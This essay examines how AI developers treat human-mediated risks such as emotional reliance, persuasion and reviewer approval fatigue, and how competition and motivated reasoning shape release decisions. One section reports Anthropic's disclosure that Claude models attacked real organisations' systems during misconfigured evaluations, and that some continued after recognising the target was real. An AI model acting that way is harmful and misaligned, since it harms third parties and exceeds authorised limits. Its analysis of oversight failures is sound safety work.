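OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance in late 2025. A language model grades whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, compliance rose from 50% to 97% with the new version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

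The company still runs such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports six tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance, and the new model did better than its predecessor on all six. Under the company's rules, the model also should not encourage relationships with users of any age that are exclusive or create dependency.

These tests grade what the model writes, which may poorly predict how it affects the user. A test that flags only replies that openly invite dependence might pass the moderately relationship-seeking systems that people in the AI Security Institute's trial found hardest to resist.

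A poor score also doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes release depend on safeguards for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Emotional reliance isn't one of them. The company can still block a launch for other reasons, and after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for doing so.

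In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks to track under its Preparedness Framework, but it moved persuasion outside the framework in the 2025 version. The company now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the framework's list of research areas. Fortune (2025) quoted a researcher at RAND Europe who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

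Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so substantially that severe harm would follow. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) then requires the company to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Except in small, low-risk trials, the company can't release the model until internal reviewers accept that argument.

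Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a finding about human behaviour can in principle delay a release. But the company calls the relevant threshold exploratory, and it covers only deliberate misuse. It doesn't apply if millions of people come to depend on an assistant, or trust it too much, without anyone misusing it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also notes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

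It is hard to say how much of this amounts to neglect. Gausen calls human influence "somewhat under-discussed and under-researched" in AI safety, but this is an insider's impression. Neither she nor Mitchell and colleagues count the researchers, papers or money devoted to it. Even a good count wouldn't show whether the topic is neglected, because 5% of safety funding, for example, could be too little or too much, depending on how much of the danger comes through people.

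### Developers are people too

Developers' own judgement can also fail, and competition gives them reasons to accept more risk. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its release would then add little risk.

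This makes sense for a single release. But once one careless company has released a dangerous model, every other company can argue that its own release adds little risk, so the most careless company can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect but don't remove it.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to demand less evidence for a conclusion one would like to be true. A team that hopes to launch a model next week may ask whether the test results allow it to go ahead, while a team with nothing at stake might ask whether they show that the model is safe. Both teams can be sincere, but if the results are ambiguous, the first could launch and the second would have to wait.

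People can also get used to a risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle came back each time, and engineers gradually came to treat some damage as acceptable without breaking the rules or ceasing to care about safety.

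The space shuttle's past successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttles had completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, there would be about an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.9^24). An AI company that has released many models without a catastrophe could also overestimate how safe its releases are, and it could become less careful about testing.

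### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during safety tests. According to the company's own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic was working with an outside firm, Irregular, to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The exercises were fictional, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. It did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and in six test runs it attacked real targets. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards it adds to its public products, so safety depended heavily on keeping the tests isolated.

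Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic said the connection had been open from the start.

The open connection was a human error, and people missed several chances to catch it. The two companies didn't check every route to the internet before the tests, didn't monitor the logs closely as the tests ran and didn't review the records thoroughly afterwards. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models.

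More diligent spot checks might not have helped much. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, and six were harmful. Someone reading records at random would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. But when Anthropic looked specifically for internet access, it found suspicious records on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The error lasted for months mainly because nobody had checked whether the tests were really offline.

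Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, but it wouldn't have changed how the models reasoned about signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it was attacking a real system, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

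Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That may be right, but it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a developer, because a connection is easier to fix than a model. Anthropic's summary says that when a model recognised a real system and carried on, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but the company's detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR would have access to all the records.

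The incidents don't show normalization of deviance, because people have to notice a warning sign before they can get used to it, and Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection. Vaughan's explanation would fit better if METR found that staff had seen signs of internet access in earlier tests and done nothing about them.

### Ignorance, incentives or a reasoned choice?

In 2019, Irving and Askell were concerned that developers might neglect human behaviour because they didn't know enough about it. The large developers now know about the main problems. Anthropic writes about approval fatigue, and OpenAI tests for emotional reliance. But nobody, including the developers, knows how large the effects are after years of use.

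Incentives explain more. Anthropic's evidence on approval fatigue supported a change that also made its product faster to use. Developers have less to gain from remedies that slow users down, such as making them record their own judgement first. If incentives are the main cause, we would expect developers to adopt the remedies that help sales and postpone the others. OpenAI had other incentives to work on emotional reliance, even though less attached users might use ChatGPT less. It introduced its test after a lawsuit and widely reported protests over GPT-4o.

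Developers might also have good reasons to work on other risks first. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Gradual dependence is hard to measure and may be reversible, so it could fail this test while an engineered virus passes. Google DeepMind similarly argues against very costly security for manipulative models, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Some defences may work, but the labels and warnings that researchers have tested gave people limited protection at best.

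Requiring a risk to be measurable also favours risks that somebody has already studied. A company that never tries to measure skill loss among its users can't show that the loss is measurable, so it has no reason under its own criteria to track it.

A more basic difficulty is that human behaviour affects the other risks too. Gausen calls AI influence over people a weak link in many risks, including the loss of control over AI systems. Suppose a company gives priority to preventing cyberattacks and expects a human reviewer to stop 90% of its agents' dangerous commands. If the reviewer stops only 13.6%, as people did in Anthropic's test, about 86 of every 100 will get through instead of 10. Even a company that cares only about cyberattacks therefore has a reason to study its reviewers.

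Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because a company can sincerely adopt criteria that happen to suit it. OpenAI's response to new laws provides some evidence. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on harmful manipulation. Research on persuasion had advanced since OpenAI dropped the subject from its other framework, so it may have changed its mind. But OpenAI (2026) presents the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU.
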